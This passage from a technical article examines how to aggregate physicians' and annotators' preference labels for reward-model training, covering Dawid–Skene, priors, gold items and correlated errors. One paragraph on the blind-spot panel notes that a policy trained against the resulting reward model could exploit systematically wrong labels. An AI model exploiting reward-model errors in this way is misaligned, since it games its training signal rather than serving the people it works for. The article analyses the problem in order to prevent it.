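The first round greatly overestimates the colleagues' reliability, because each of them helps form the majority they are judged against. By the sixth round, EM rates Expert 1's answer as more likely to be correct even when both colleagues disagree with it. Getting within a percentage point of 0.90 takes several hundred more rounds. Dawid and Skene called EM "slow but sure", while Zhao gives 5 to 20 rounds as typical. The 20-round cap in the lecture's sample code would stop this run far too early.

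### How agreement reveals accuracy

It may seem odd that votes alone can show who is right. The information comes from how often each pair of experts agrees. Under the one-coin model, two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement of 1 and 2 = p_1 × p_2 + (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2)

Let s = 2p − 1, which is 0 for an expert who guesses and 1 for an expert who is always right. The equation then simplifies to

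2 × agreement − 1 = s_1 × s_2

Three experts form three pairs, so there are three equations for three unknowns. Write m_12 for 2 × agreement − 1 between Experts 1 and 2, and likewise for the other pairs. Then

s_1² = m_12 × m_13 / m_23

In the example, Expert 1 agrees with each colleague on 58% of items, and the colleagues agree with each other on 52%. So m_12 and m_13 are 0.16, and m_23 is 0.04. This gives an s_1² of 0.64, so s_1 is 0.8 and Expert 1's accuracy is 0.9. Dividing 0.16 by 0.8 gives 0.2 for both s_2 and s_3, so each colleague's accuracy is 0.6. The calculation uses no true labels, but the first equation holds only if the experts' mistakes are independent.

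#### Why two experts are not enough

Two experts provide one agreement rate, and many pairs of accuracies fit it. For example, two experts would agree 58% of the time if their accuracies were 0.9 and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, or 1 and 0.58.

The votes of two experts also can't determine a full confusion matrix for each expert. With two possible labels, the pair can vote in four ways, which gives three independent proportions, but the model has five unknowns, two for each expert and one for the share of items with each label. Three experts can vote in eight ways, which gives seven independent proportions for seven unknowns.

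Ibrahim and colleagues report that three annotators are also enough with more than two labels, if they label enough of the same items and their confusion matrices are invertible. With two labels, an annotator's confusion matrix is invertible unless their votes are unrelated to the truth. Some methods need only the agreement between pairs of annotators, but the simplest of these require every label to have an annotator who recognises it almost without error.

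#### Why the labels can swap

If the experts' accuracies were 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 instead of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and every true label were reversed, each combination of votes would be exactly as likely as before. This is because changing the sign of all three values of s leaves the product of any two unchanged. The votes alone are therefore not enough to distinguish a good panel from one that is usually wrong.

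The developer needs an assumption to choose between the two solutions. In the one-coin model, knowing that one annotator is right more than half the time is enough, according to Ibrahim and colleagues. For full confusion matrices, the usual assumption is that each annotator reports the correct label more often than any particular wrong one. This is reasonable for physicians across a whole dataset, but less safe for a narrow group of items on which most of them learned the wrong rule.

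#### Why small samples give unstable estimates

The formula for s_1² divides by the colleagues' agreement, which is only 0.04, so a small error in that agreement changes the result substantially. With 10,000 items, the standard error of their 52% agreement rate is half a percentage point. If the observed rate is 52.5%, Expert 1's estimated accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.86, and if it is 51.5%, the estimate rises to 0.96. With 500 items, the standard error is 2.2 points. If the observed rate is too high by that amount, the estimate falls to 0.78. If it is too low by that amount, it is below 50%, and the formula has no valid solution.

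The estimate of an expert's accuracy is much steadier when the expert's colleagues are more accurate. If both colleagues have an accuracy of 0.8, a similar error with 500 items keeps the estimate for Expert 1 between 0.88 and 0.93. So the method is most precise on panels where majority vote already works well and weighting would help least.

Rotating panels make the problem worse. The eight physicians described in the first section, who re-labelled 50 cases, mostly worked two to a case. If the work was spread evenly, any two of them had only two or three cases in common, which is too few for their agreement rate to show much about either physician's reliability.

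More categories also mean more parameters to estimate. For the five anaesthetists and four categories, the model has 63 free parameters to estimate from 315 ratings. Only three patients in the published solution belong to category 4, so all the model's estimates of how the anaesthetists rate such patients depend on those three.

### Priors

With so little data, maximum likelihood often returns error rates of exactly 0 or 1. One anaesthetist gave a 4 to only three patients, the same three that Dawid and Skene's solution put in category 4. The model therefore estimated a zero probability that this anaesthetist would give a 4 to a category 3 patient. Five of the seven ratings for one of these patients were a 3, but the zero still ruled out category 3 because the model multiplies the probabilities of the individual ratings.

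A prior prevents this by adding imaginary ratings to the real ones. Pullin and colleagues use the equivalent of eight imaginary ratings for each expert and true label, 60% of them correct. With two labels that means 4.8 correct ratings and 3.2 incorrect ones. If the true labels were known, an expert with c correct answers out of n would get the estimate

(4.8 + c) / (8 + n)

With this prior, the refitted model gave the disputed patient a 0.98 probability of being in category 3. Its classifications differed from the 1979 solution for four of the 45 patients, and no independent record shows which version is right.

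The reliability estimates also depend on how the software summarises the plausible values of each error rate. Both fits by Pullin and colleagues put only one patient in category 4. When the software reported only the most probable value of each error rate, the anaesthetists' estimated accuracy on category 4 was 0.96 or 0.97. When it averaged over all plausible values, the estimates were between 0.63 and 0.69. The lower figures are more sensible for a category with one patient, and the paper recommends averaging.

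The choice of prior can also decide the outcome by itself. If a physician is right on all 13 available cases, the raw estimate of their accuracy is 1, which would give them infinite weight. Applying the prior above to a single overall accuracy lowers the estimate to 0.85. Pullin and colleagues compare their choice with the prior in the user's guide to Stan, a language for statistical modelling. For two labels, the Stan prior is equivalent to adding five correct ratings and one incorrect one, which gives the same physician an estimate of 0.95. The physician's vote then multiplies the odds by 18 instead of 5.6. Thirteen cases are too few to show which estimate is closer to the truth, so a developer should check whether the labels change under another reasonable prior.

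### Pooling across experts

A developer can learn a prior from the other experts instead of choosing one by hand. A partially pooled, or hierarchical, model assumes that the experts' error rates come from a shared distribution, and it estimates that distribution's average and spread along with its other parameters. Each expert's estimated error rate moves towards the group average, and it moves less the more votes the expert has cast.

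Suppose the group average is 0.85 and counts as 20 imaginary ratings. The physician with 13 correct answers out of 13 gets an estimate of 0.91. A physician with 380 correct answers out of 400 gets 0.945, barely below the raw accuracy of 0.95.

Paun and Simpson (2021), in *Aggregating and Learning from Multiple Annotators*, recommend pooling information across experts when data are sparse, such as early in a labelling project. They expect pooling to perform about the same as separate estimates when there are plenty of votes. A single panel of three benefits less, since three people reveal little about how much experts vary. A developer whose panels draw on dozens of physicians can pool across all of them.

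Pooling can go wrong if the experts fall into distinct groups, because the overall average may describe none of them. Paun and Simpson discuss a model that sorts annotators into communities and moves the estimate for each annotator towards the profile of their community. In a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another, the model put 88% of the annotators in a generally accurate community and 12% in one that leaned towards answering no. A developer could look for a similar division between physicians who favour caution and those who favour brevity, though a few dozen experts may be too few to find it reliably.

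### Gold items

Gold items have labels that the developer knows independently of the panel. When running EM, the developer fixes these items' label probabilities at 0 or 1 and lets the algorithm estimate the rest. Ibrahim and colleagues note that even a few known labels can make EM's estimates of the confusion matrices more accurate.

Measuring an expert's accuracy from gold items alone takes many items. On 20 gold items, an expert with an accuracy of 0.8 does at least as well as one with 0.9 about a quarter of the time. At the usual 5% significance and 80% power, the developer needs roughly 110 gold items to tell an accuracy of 0.9 from a fixed benchmark of 0.8. Telling an expert with an accuracy of 0.9 from one with 0.8 takes about 200 items each. At ten minutes per comparison and Mercor's advertised rates for physicians, 200 items would cost $3,700 to $8,300 per physician.

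Often, however, the developer doesn't need to distinguish an accuracy of 0.9 from 0.8. If the two colleagues have accuracies of 0.8, they outvote the third expert whether that expert's accuracy is 0.8 or 0.9, and only the soft label changes. The winner changes when an expert is much better or worse than the rest. About 30 items per expert are enough to tell an accuracy of 0.9 from 0.6, so the developer can use a small gold set to find the physicians whose votes most need a lower weight.

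The choice of items for the gold set matters as much as their number. Questions with textbook answers are probably easier than the ones that split a panel, so an expert who gets 95% of them right may do much worse on a borderline dosing question. Gold labels taken from the majority vote of similar experts would repeat any mistakes those experts share. For the dosing example, the developer would want gold pairs in which the confident answer is wrong because it doesn't account for kidney function, with labels based on current prescribing data or on what happened to the patient.

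### What the model counts as true

Paun and Simpson note that most models of this kind assume every item has one correct label. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that this assumption does not always hold, for example in medical diagnosis. The model's "true" label is the one that best explains the pattern of agreement among the experts. If the experts have different standards, the model still estimates one true label per item and treats departures from it as errors.

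Suppose three physicians each mistakenly choose the answer they consider worse on 10% of comparisons. On 70% of pairs, the better answer depends on a medical fact. On the other 30%, both answers are medically sound and differ only in how many cautions they include. Two physicians prefer the shorter answer and the third prefers the fuller one. The first two agree on 82% of pairs, and the third agrees with each of them on 62.8%.

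The agreement formula estimates the first two physicians' accuracy at 0.90 and the third's at 0.66, even though the third is just as accurate as the others on medical facts. The lower estimate gives the third physician less than one-third of the weight of either colleague on every pair, including those about drug doses.

The reliability model also does badly on pairs where the choice depends on how much caution an answer should include. When the two physicians who prefer brevity outvote the third, the model gives the shorter answer a 0.98 probability of being better, whereas the raw vote would have given 0.67. This turns a difference in standards into a near-certain label, and a reward model trained on it would learn that leaving out cautions is almost always right. The reliability model also can't distinguish the third physician's standard from a repeated medical mistake.

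Asking about the dose and the presentation separately, as Coyne recommends, would solve part of this problem. The developer could then estimate the physicians' reliability on the dose question alone, where the third physician would get full weight. For the presentation question, Zhao cautions that the Dawid–Skene model may not help with subjective tasks, because they may have no true label.

The model also assumes that each expert's error rates stay the same from item to item and over time. Zhao lists fatigue and a changing understanding of the task as reasons they might not. Paun and Simpson point out that difficult items break conditional independence even if the experts never influence one another, because every expert is more likely to get those items wrong. Some extensions of the model add a difficulty parameter for each item, but a panel of three provides only three votes to estimate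 it.

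## Why shared errors defeat voting and reliability models

Majority vote and the Dawid–Skene model both rely on the other experts usually being right when one is wrong. This condition fails if, for example, all the experts learned from the same outdated dosing table.

### The effective number of experts

The cost of shared errors is easiest to see in averaged ratings. Suppose n experts rate the same response, and each rating is the true quality plus an error. Every error has variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is

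variance = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The first term in the square brackets comes from the experts' own variances, and the second from the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of experts. Averaging m experts with independent errors would give a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective number of experts:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

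| Experts hired | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.5, three experts count as 1.5 independent experts, ten count as 1.8, and no number counts as more than 2. For any positive correlation ρ, the ceiling is 1/ρ, because the variance of the panel's average is ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n. Hiring more experts shrinks the second term, because their separate errors cancel out. The first term comes from the errors they share, and it stays the same however many experts the developer hires. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes it as a constant penalty.

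The idea goes back to *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), in which Clemen and Winkler studied sources whose estimation errors follow a joint normal distribution. They showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and called the upper bounds "remarkably low".

The formula has the same denominator as Spearman–Brown, but Spearman–Brown uses the correlation between ratings, which can come from real differences in quality or from shared errors. A panel of a thousand psychiatrists who share errors would therefore have very high reliability and still make those errors.

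The effective number describes how precise an average is but does not predict how often a majority vote is right. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) makes this point about language models that judge other models' answers. Ten such judges had an average error correlation of 0.21, which made them worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were worth only 1.4. High accuracy therefore does not guarantee independent errors, at least among language models.

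Hossain and colleagues also found that the effective number can rise while the majority's decisions become less reliable. They reversed the reference labels on pairs where a group of judges with a strong position bias already favoured the other response. As they raised the share of reversed labels to 20%, the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

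### A panel with a blind spot

A simple example shows how shared errors affect votes. Suppose three physicians are all wrong on the same 10% of items, such as those where an outdated dosing table misleads them. On the other 90%, each is independently right 90% of the time. Each physician's overall accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

The panel is unanimously right on 0.9 × 0.9³ = 65.6% of items and unanimously wrong on 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1³ = 10.1%. So 13.3% of its unanimous verdicts are wrong (10.1 / 75.7). The table compares this panel with three physicians who are also right 81% of the time but make their mistakes independently.

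| | Shared blind spot | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each physician | 81% | 81% |
| Items with a unanimous verdict | 75.7% | 53.8% |
| Unanimous verdicts that are wrong | 13.3% | 1.3% |
| Two-to-one verdicts that are wrong | 10.0% | 19.0% |
| All majority verdicts that are wrong | 12.5% | 9.5% |

When the panel with the blind spot is unanimous, it is wrong ten times as often as the other panel is when unanimous, and more often than when its own members split two to one. A developer would probably still take it for the better panel, because its members agree far more often. Sending only the split votes to a senior reviewer would leave every blind-spot error uncorrected.

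A unanimous verdict is even less trustworthy when the panel is larger. If five physicians share a blind spot, 15.8% of their unanimous verdicts are wrong, and with ten physicians, 24.2% are. Each extra physician agrees with the rest on blind-spot items, but may make a mistake on an ordinary item and keep a correct verdict from being unanimous. The majority's overall error rate falls as the panel grows, but never below 10%.

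*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all 14 are wrong on about one item in 20 million. If the hidden variables behind their errors have a correlation of 0.2, all 14 are wrong on about one item in 2,000. At a correlation of 0.5, they are all wrong on one in 66.

In the blind-spot model, the physicians' errors have a correlation of 0.47, but the same correlation can arise in other ways. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) describes voters who sometimes all copy a single vote and otherwise decide independently. If physicians all copied a single vote 47% of the time, their errors would also have a correlation of 0.47, but their joint mistakes would fall on all kinds of items.

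A reward model would learn different things from these two panels. Scattered joint mistakes mostly weaken the training signal. In the blind-spot panel, about 80% of the majority's wrong labels fall on one kind of item, and every label on those items is wrong, so a policy trained against the reward model could exploit the error. Soft labels would not help, because all three physicians choose the same wrong answer on those items, which gives it a probability of 1.

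### How reliability models reward shared mistakes

Reliability weighting can make this worse, because the Dawid–Skene model judges experts by how well they agree with each other. In an extreme case, Experts 1 and 2 always give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time. Expert 3 is right 80% of the time, independently of them. Using the agreement formula from the previous section, m_12 is 1, while m_13 and m_23 are both 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Then

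s_1² = 1 × 0.24 / 0.24 = 1

s_3² = 0.24 × 0.24 / 1 = 0.0576

The formula estimates an accuracy of 100% for Experts 1 and 2 and 62% for Expert 3. The weighted vote always matches Experts 1 and 2 and is right on 70% of items, although Expert 3 alone would have been right on 80%.

This can happen even when the experts aren't identical. Suppose Experts 1 and 2 have the 10% blind spot, which gives each an accuracy of 81%, while Expert 3 is independently right on 90% of all items. With unlimited data, the Dawid–Skene model estimates the accuracy of Experts 1 and 2 at 91% and that of Expert 3 at 80%, so the best expert gets the lowest score.

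| Event | Share of items | Actual probability | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree, and they are right | 66.7% | 98% | 99.8% |
| Expert 3 dissents, and Expert 3 is right | 17.1% | 57% | 4% |
| Expert 1 or 2 dissents, and the dissenter is right | 16.2% | 10% | 20% |

The first probability in each row is the chance of being right given that pattern of votes. More than half of Expert 3's dissents are on items in the other two experts' blind spot, but the model treats their matching mistakes as independent evidence and gives Expert 3 a 4% chance of being right. Majority vote would choose the same wrong answers, but the two-to-one split would at least indicate some doubt.

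Checking how well the model fits the votes would not reveal the problem, because three independent experts with accuracies of 91%, 91% and 80% would produce exactly the vote shares in the table.

### What votes alone cannot reveal

More data or a better model cannot always fix this, because sometimes the votes do not contain the answer. Suppose a second panel has no blind spot, but 10% of its items are so easy that every physician gets them right. On the other 90%, each physician is independently right 90% of the time. Both panels are unanimous on their respective 10% of items, although the first is wrong about them and the second is right.

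If the developer shuffles the order of the two answers, the votes from these panels have exactly the same distribution, whatever the panel size or number of items. But 13.3% of the first panel's unanimous verdicts are wrong, compared with about 0.1% of the second's. The Dawid–Skene model estimates that each physician is 91% accurate when fitted to either panel of three, which is correct for the second panel but ten percentage points too high for the first.

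In *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data*, Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues (2023) likewise note that labelers may agree because they are all accurate, because they are all inaccurate, or because they rely on similar decision processes. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) prove that agreement sets an upper limit on the annotators' average accuracy, provided that one annotator being right never makes another less likely to be right. The limit is 94% for the blind-spot panel, but the proof gives no matching lower limit.

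A developer can sometimes tell from the votes alone that the experts' errors are dependent. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues, 2020) solves the independent model exactly for three classifiers. If the errors are dependent, the solution for the share of items with each label usually contains an irrational square root, which is impossible for a finite sample. But the test can fail when all the accuracies are equal and all the correlations are equal, as they are in the blind-spot model. The paper also says that the test has limited practical use, because real classifiers almost always have some correlation. And a developer who detected dependence still would not know whether the experts share knowledge or a mistake.

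Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests without a definitive reference test have the same problem, because tests that measure the same biological signal tend to fail on the same patients. These researchers use latent class models, the family that includes Dawid–Skene. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, found that adding terms for dependence between tests left them with more unknowns than the data could determine. With three experts and two labels, the basic model already has as many unknowns as the votes can determine, so adding even one term for a pair of experts gives it too many.

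The analyst therefore needs outside knowledge. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends deciding in advance which tests are dependent, based on how they work. A developer could record where each physician on a panel trained and which references they use. These records would show which physicians might share mistakes, but not which of their answers are wrong.

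### Weights that account for dependence

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, drop the independence assumption. They borrow a model that physicists developed for magnets, in which neighbouring particles tend to line up. For votes J_j of 0 or 1 and a true label y,

P(votes given y) ∝ exp[ sum over judges of h_j × J_j + sum over pairs of W_jk × J_j × J_k ]

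The number h_j describes judge j's own tendency to vote 1. The coupling W_jk is positive if judges j and k tend to vote 1 together, and negative if they tend not to. Setting every W to zero restores independence.

#### The three-judge reversal

In the paper's example, judges 1 and 3 tend to vote alike and judge 2 tends to differ from them. Both labels are equally likely before the vote, and judges 1, 2 and 3 vote 0, 1 and 1. The true probability of label 1 is then 0.038, but a model that assumes the judges err independently puts it at 0.968, even with the correct error rates for each judge.

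The reversal happens because judges 2 and 3 almost never both vote 1. When they do, the true label is about 28 times more likely to be 0 than 1. The independent model doesn't account for this because it multiplies the judges' separate probabilities.

The example is rather artificial. Judges 1 and 3 usually vote against the true label, and the votes 0, 1, 1 occur on only about one item in 400. Over all eight combinations of votes, assuming independence raises the error rate from 13.8% to 16.2%. So ignoring dependence can produce a confident mistake on a particular item while having a modest effect overall.

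#### When more judges do not help

Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that a rule that assumes independence can keep making errors however many judges are added, even if every judge is right more often than not. In their construction, the judges vote almost independently when the true label is 0. When it is 1, they vote as a bloc, usually for 1 but sometimes for 0. The rule is wrong whenever the bloc votes 0. If half the items have label 1 and the bloc is right on 80% of those, the rule's error rate approaches 10% as the number of judges grows.

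A rule that accounts for the bloc can bring the error rate close to zero. In this construction, an unusually large majority in either direction is a sign that the true label is 1, so the rule depends only on the size of the majority, not its direction.

A developer comparing answers A and B usually can't use this method. If the order is shuffled, experts are just as likely to vote as a bloc when A is better as when B is better, so a large majority doesn't show which answer is right. The method might work for labels such as "safe" and "unsafe" if experts vote as a bloc on only one of them. For three physicians who share the blind spot and see the answers in shuffled order, no rule based on votes alone can beat majority vote, which is wrong on 12.5% of items.

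#### When the weights help

If the couplings between judges are the same for both labels, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights adjusted for the dependence. If the couplings differ, the best rule also depends on which pairs of judges agree.

These adjustments can help only if someone on the panel doesn't share the mistake. In the table where Experts 1 and 2 had a blind spot and Expert 3 didn't, a rule that accounted for this would side with Expert 3 and be right on 90% of items, compared with 87.5% for majority vote. When all three have the blind spot, there is no correct dissent to give more weight to.

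The developer also needs enough experts to estimate the couplings. With three experts, the votes provide only seven proportions, while the model with the same couplings for both labels has ten unknowns and the model with different couplings has 13. Four experts provide just enough proportions for the first model, and five for the second. Even then, the answer may not be unique, and priors can supply the missing information only by adding assumptions.

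Balasubramanian and colleagues tested their method on six language-model judges, using 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled items per task to fit the models.

| Task | Couplings differ by label | Same couplings for both labels | Weighted vote, independence assumed | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Toxicity of a comment | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
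| Accuracy of a summary | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The figures are accuracies, averaged over 20 trials. The gains are substantial, but the researchers tuned the models' settings by hand for the best performance, which may have inflated the results of the more flexible models. The toxicity labels came from a vote of human annotators, so accuracy on that task measures agreement with that vote. None of the tests used human experts as judges. The theorems apply to people as well as language models, but the gains may be a different size with people.

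Hossain and colleagues, who also studied language-model judges, had less success. They tested two methods for choosing which majority labels to keep. One counts support from outside the group of judges that fail together, and the other discounts correlated votes in general. They compared both with keeping the labels that at least 75% of judges supported. When the judges shared few errors, both methods kept slightly more wrong labels than the 75% rule. When a group of judges failed together, counting outside support raised the share of correct labels by 2 to 5 percentage points, but discounting correlated votes lowered it by up to 3 points. Neither method beat majority vote on eight factuality datasets. Knowing which judges fail together seems to matter more than knowing only that their errors are correlated.

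### Correction with known error rates

A developer with gold items can measure the panel's error rates directly instead of inferring them from agreement. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) uses known error rates to check whether a model's predicted probabilities match the true frequencies when only unreliable labels are available.

Suppose a developer records A = 1 if the panel's majority prefers the confident answer and A = 0 if it prefers the cautious one. Let a be the probability that A is 1 when the cautious answer is truly better, and b the probability that A is 1 when the confident answer is truly better. If the confident answer is truly better on a share t of the pairs, the average of A is a + (b − a)t. Solving for t suggests a corrected label for each pair:

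corrected label = (A − a) / (b − a)

Suppose that on gold items the panel chooses the confident answer 30% of the time when it is worse (a = 0.30) and 95% of the time when it is better (b = 0.95). If the panel chooses the confident answer on 56% of new pairs, the corrected labels average (0.56 − 0.30) / 0.65 = 0.40, so the confident answer is better on 40% of those pairs. More votes with the same error rates would not remove this bias.

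The same correction works for training a reward model. The loss in the first section is linear in the label y, so replacing y with the corrected label gives the same expected loss as the true labels. In this example, the corrected label is 1.08 for a vote for the confident answer and −0.46 for a vote for the cautious one. Labels outside 0 to 1 can push the loss on a single pair towards minus infinity, so the developer also has to stop the scores from growing without limit.

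This works even if the experts' errors aren't independent. The developer measures the majority verdict as if it came from a single annotator, so a and b already include any shared mistakes. Hanada and Futami need conditional independence only when they estimate unknown error rates from the votes.

#### What the correction requires

The correction works only if a and b differ, because otherwise the panel's verdict carries no information. If they are close, the correction magnifies random noise. A gap of 0.2 multiplies the noise in each label by five, so the developer needs 25 times as many items for an equally precise average.

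The error rates also can't depend on any feature of the pair except which answer is truly better. A blind spot breaks this condition. Suppose a developer measures the blind-spot panel on a random set of gold items, finds that the majority is wrong 12.5% of the time, and applies that rate everywhere. The corrected label for the truly better answer averages 1 across all items, as it should, but it averages 1.13 on ordinary items and −0.17 on blind-spot items, so the reward model would still learn to prefer the wrong dose.

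The developer can avoid this by measuring error rates separately for each kind of item. On blind-spot items, where the panel is always wrong, the formula then reverses every vote and recovers the right labels. If the panel were right half the time on those items, its votes wouldn't help identify the right labels. Either way, the developer has to suspect the blind spot before collecting gold items for it, and needs gold labels from a source that doesn't share it.

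A small gold set can at least show that something is wrong if it includes items on which the panel is unanimous. With 30 such items, the developer has a 99% chance of finding at least one wrong verdict from the blind-spot panel, compared with about 4% for the panel whose agreement came from easy items. The developer would need more of these items to work out what the wrong verdicts have in common, and finding ten wrong verdicts would take about 75.

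## Tests with known answers: reliability models against majority vote

To score an aggregation rule, a researcher needs true labels that the rule never sees. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true labels and then generates the votes. Benchmarks of real annotations come with reference labels from another source. The Dawid–Skene model has beaten majority vote in both kinds of test, but its lead is larger and more consistent in simulation.

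### Twelve simulated annotators

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) compared aggregation rules for a system that sorts items on shop receipts. Each simulated run had 12 annotators and 1,500 items, with true labels split evenly between positive and negative. Five annotators were experts who were right 85–97% of the time, five were mediocre (58–72%), and two were "adversarial" (35–50%). For each item, the simulation picked three, five or seven different annotators and generated each vote independently from that annotator's accuracy.

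Beskorovainyi averaged the results over 60 runs and then tried two variations. One replaced the adversarial pair with mediocre annotators. The other kept the original group but made everyone ten percentage points worse at recognising positives and ten points better at recognising negatives.

| Annotators | Votes per item | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | 3 | 81.2% | 88.2% |
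| | 5 | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| | 7 | 91.0% | 97.0% |
| No adversarial annotators | 3 | 85.4% | 88.7% |
| | 5 | 91.1% | 94.6% |
| | 7 | 94.2% | 97.2% |
| Positives missed more often | 3 | 79.4% | 88.1% |
| | 5 | 84.1% | 95.0% |
| | 7 | 86.8% | 97.5% |

Dawid–Skene beat majority vote by 6 to 7 points with the original group, by 3.0 to 3.5 points without adversarial annotators, and by 8.7 to 10.8 points when annotators missed more positives.

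Almost the whole gain comes from letting one expert overrule two mediocre annotators. Without adversarial annotators, 105 of the 220 possible panels of three contain exactly one expert. If experts are right 91% of the time and mediocre annotators 65%, the midpoints of their ranges, the majority on such a panel is right 84% of the time, compared with 91% for the expert alone. On every other panel, the weighted vote and the majority choose the same winner. The expected overall gain is therefore 3.5 points, close to the 3.3 in the table.

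The gain with uneven errors is probably slightly overstated. An expert with an accuracy above 90% would have to recognise more than 100% of negatives, so the rate is capped at 100%. Such an expert never reports a false positive, so a single positive vote from them is enough to show that the item is positive. With preference labels in shuffled order, most of the gain from uneven errors disappears unless the developer recodes the labels by content.

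The simulation is also designed to satisfy the Dawid–Skene model's assumptions that votes are independent and error rates are constant. Even with three votes per item, each annotator casts about 375 votes. The results therefore show what the model can gain under favourable conditions.

A simpler reliability score did much worse. Beskorovainyi tested one from a production system. Each annotator's weight starts at 1, rises by 0.1 when they agree with the weighted verdict, up to a maximum of 2, and falls by 0.1 when they disagree. With three votes per item, weighting by this score was no more accurate than majority vote. Anyone who agrees with the verdict more than half the time drifts towards the maximum, so experts and mediocre annotators both ended with a median weight of 2.0. The log-odds weighting from the earlier section would give the typical expert a weight of 2.31 and the typical mediocre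 annotator 0.62.

Better labels also produced better classifiers, though not always. Beskorovainyi scored the classifiers by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of items called positive that really are) and recall (the share of positive items the classifier finds). With three votes per item, a classifier based on short character sequences scored 0.956 when trained on majority labels, 0.973 when trained on Dawid–Skene labels and 0.997 when trained on the true labels. A classifier based on whole words scored 0.952 when trained on either majority or Dawid–Skene labels.

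### Benchmarks on real annotations

*Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2017) compared 17 methods on five datasets of answers from online crowd workers. Four of the datasets have categorical labels.

| Task | Answers per item | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two listings describe the same product? | 3 | 89.66% | 93.66% |
| Is a tweet positive about a company? | 20 | 93.31% | 96.00% |
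| How relevant is a document to a topic? | 4.9 | 54.19% | 61.30% |
| What age rating does a website need? | 8.4 | 36.04% | 36.05% |

The product task, with three answers per item, is the closest to a small panel, and it shows uneven errors in real data. Workers easily spotted that two products were different, since one mismatch was enough, but often failed to recognise the same product under two descriptions. Only about one pair in eight was a true match, so answering "different" every time would be about 88% accurate. F1 for finding the matches is therefore a better measure than accuracy, and it rose from 59% with majority vote to 72% with Dawid–Skene.

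On the website task, none of the ten methods that Zheng and colleagues tried beat majority vote by more than half a point. The workers didn't disagree much; on average, their answers were about as mixed as a 77–23 split between two of the four ratings. Yet the majority matched the reference label on barely a third of the sites. The workers may have shared a standard that differed from the reference, or the reference labels may be faulty. In either case, estimating reliability from agreement couldn't fix the mismatch.

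Weighting workers did not help with numerical ratings. In the fifth dataset, workers scored the emotion in short texts from −100 to 100. The plain average differed from the reference score by 12.0 points, and the three methods that weighted workers differed from it by 12.2 to 16.4. This is only one dataset, but it is a reason to be cautious about weighting scores like those of the three psychiatrists.

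Zheng and colleagues also used each worker's results on 20 gold items to set the starting reliability estimates, which Dawid–Skene could then revise. Only the tweet workers had taken such a test, so the researchers simulated tests for the other workers by resampling each worker's answers. Dawid–Skene's accuracy changed by less than half a point on three of the four tasks and rose by about one point on the website task. When the researchers instead kept the gold items' known labels fixed throughout, accuracy generally rose with the share of gold items.

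*Truth Inference at Scale* (Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2019) extended the comparison to 19 datasets, including some of the earlier ones. Majority vote averaged 81.96% and Dawid–Skene 83.09%. The 1.1-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.17), because Dawid–Skene scored higher on some datasets and lower on others.

The paper's abstract is harsher, stating that most models do worse than majority vote when workers are good and each item has at least five labels. The results table doesn't support this in general, since seven of the nine existing methods had a higher average accuracy than majority vote. The evidence better fits a small, unreliable improvement over majority vote than a loss.

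Li and colleagues found that confusion matrices did well when workers behaved very differently from one category to another, and poorly when there were too few votes or some categories were rare. In the music dataset, workers sorted clips into ten genres. A ten-by-ten confusion matrix has 90 free probabilities, but the average worker labelled only 67 clips. A matrix for preference labels with two options has far fewer probabilities to estimate, so a developer can avoid much of this problem.

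All of these datasets come from crowd workers. Zheng and colleagues paid workers three cents for each batch of 20 tweets. Licensed specialists probably vary less in skill, so weighting them by reliability would help less.

### Models of item difficulty

The Dawid–Skene model gives an expert the same error rates on easy and hard items. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, introduced a model called GLAD that adds a difficulty for each item. The probability that expert j is right on item i is

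P(correct) = sigmoid(d_i × q_j)

The number q_j is the expert's ability, which is 0 for someone who guesses. The number d_i is always positive and is larger for easier items. An expert with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when d_i is 1, but only 62% of the time when d_i is 0.25.

If answers A and B are equally likely to be better before the vote, the log-odds for A are

d_i × (total ability of the experts who chose A − total ability of those who chose B)

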